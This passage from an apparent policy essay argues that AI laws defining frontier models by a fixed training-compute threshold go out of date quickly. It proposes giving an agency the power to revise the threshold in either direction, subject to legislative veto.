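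Keeping the definition in the legislature creates its own accountability problem. Members are formally responsible for a number that few of them could explain, and voters can't tell whether it came from a member, a fellow or a company's draft. The number also becomes outdated while members work on other bills. If the compute used to train the largest models grows fourfold a year, it will increase 64-fold between reviews in a legislature that revisits the subject every three years.

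The two approaches can be combined. A law could state its purpose and set a starting threshold, then require an agency to propose raising or lowering it by a fixed date and to publish its reasons. The change would take effect unless the legislature passed a law to stop it, whereas under California's procedure even a good recommendation has no effect until busy legislators act on it. The agency would also need the power to replace compute with another measure, as Bommasani and colleagues advised.

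Legislators wouldn't need to know whether 10^25 or 10^26 is the right threshold this year, but they would still need to know that compute is a proxy and that any fixed threshold goes out of date. Otherwise, they might give an agency the power to raise the threshold and forget to give it the power to lower it.
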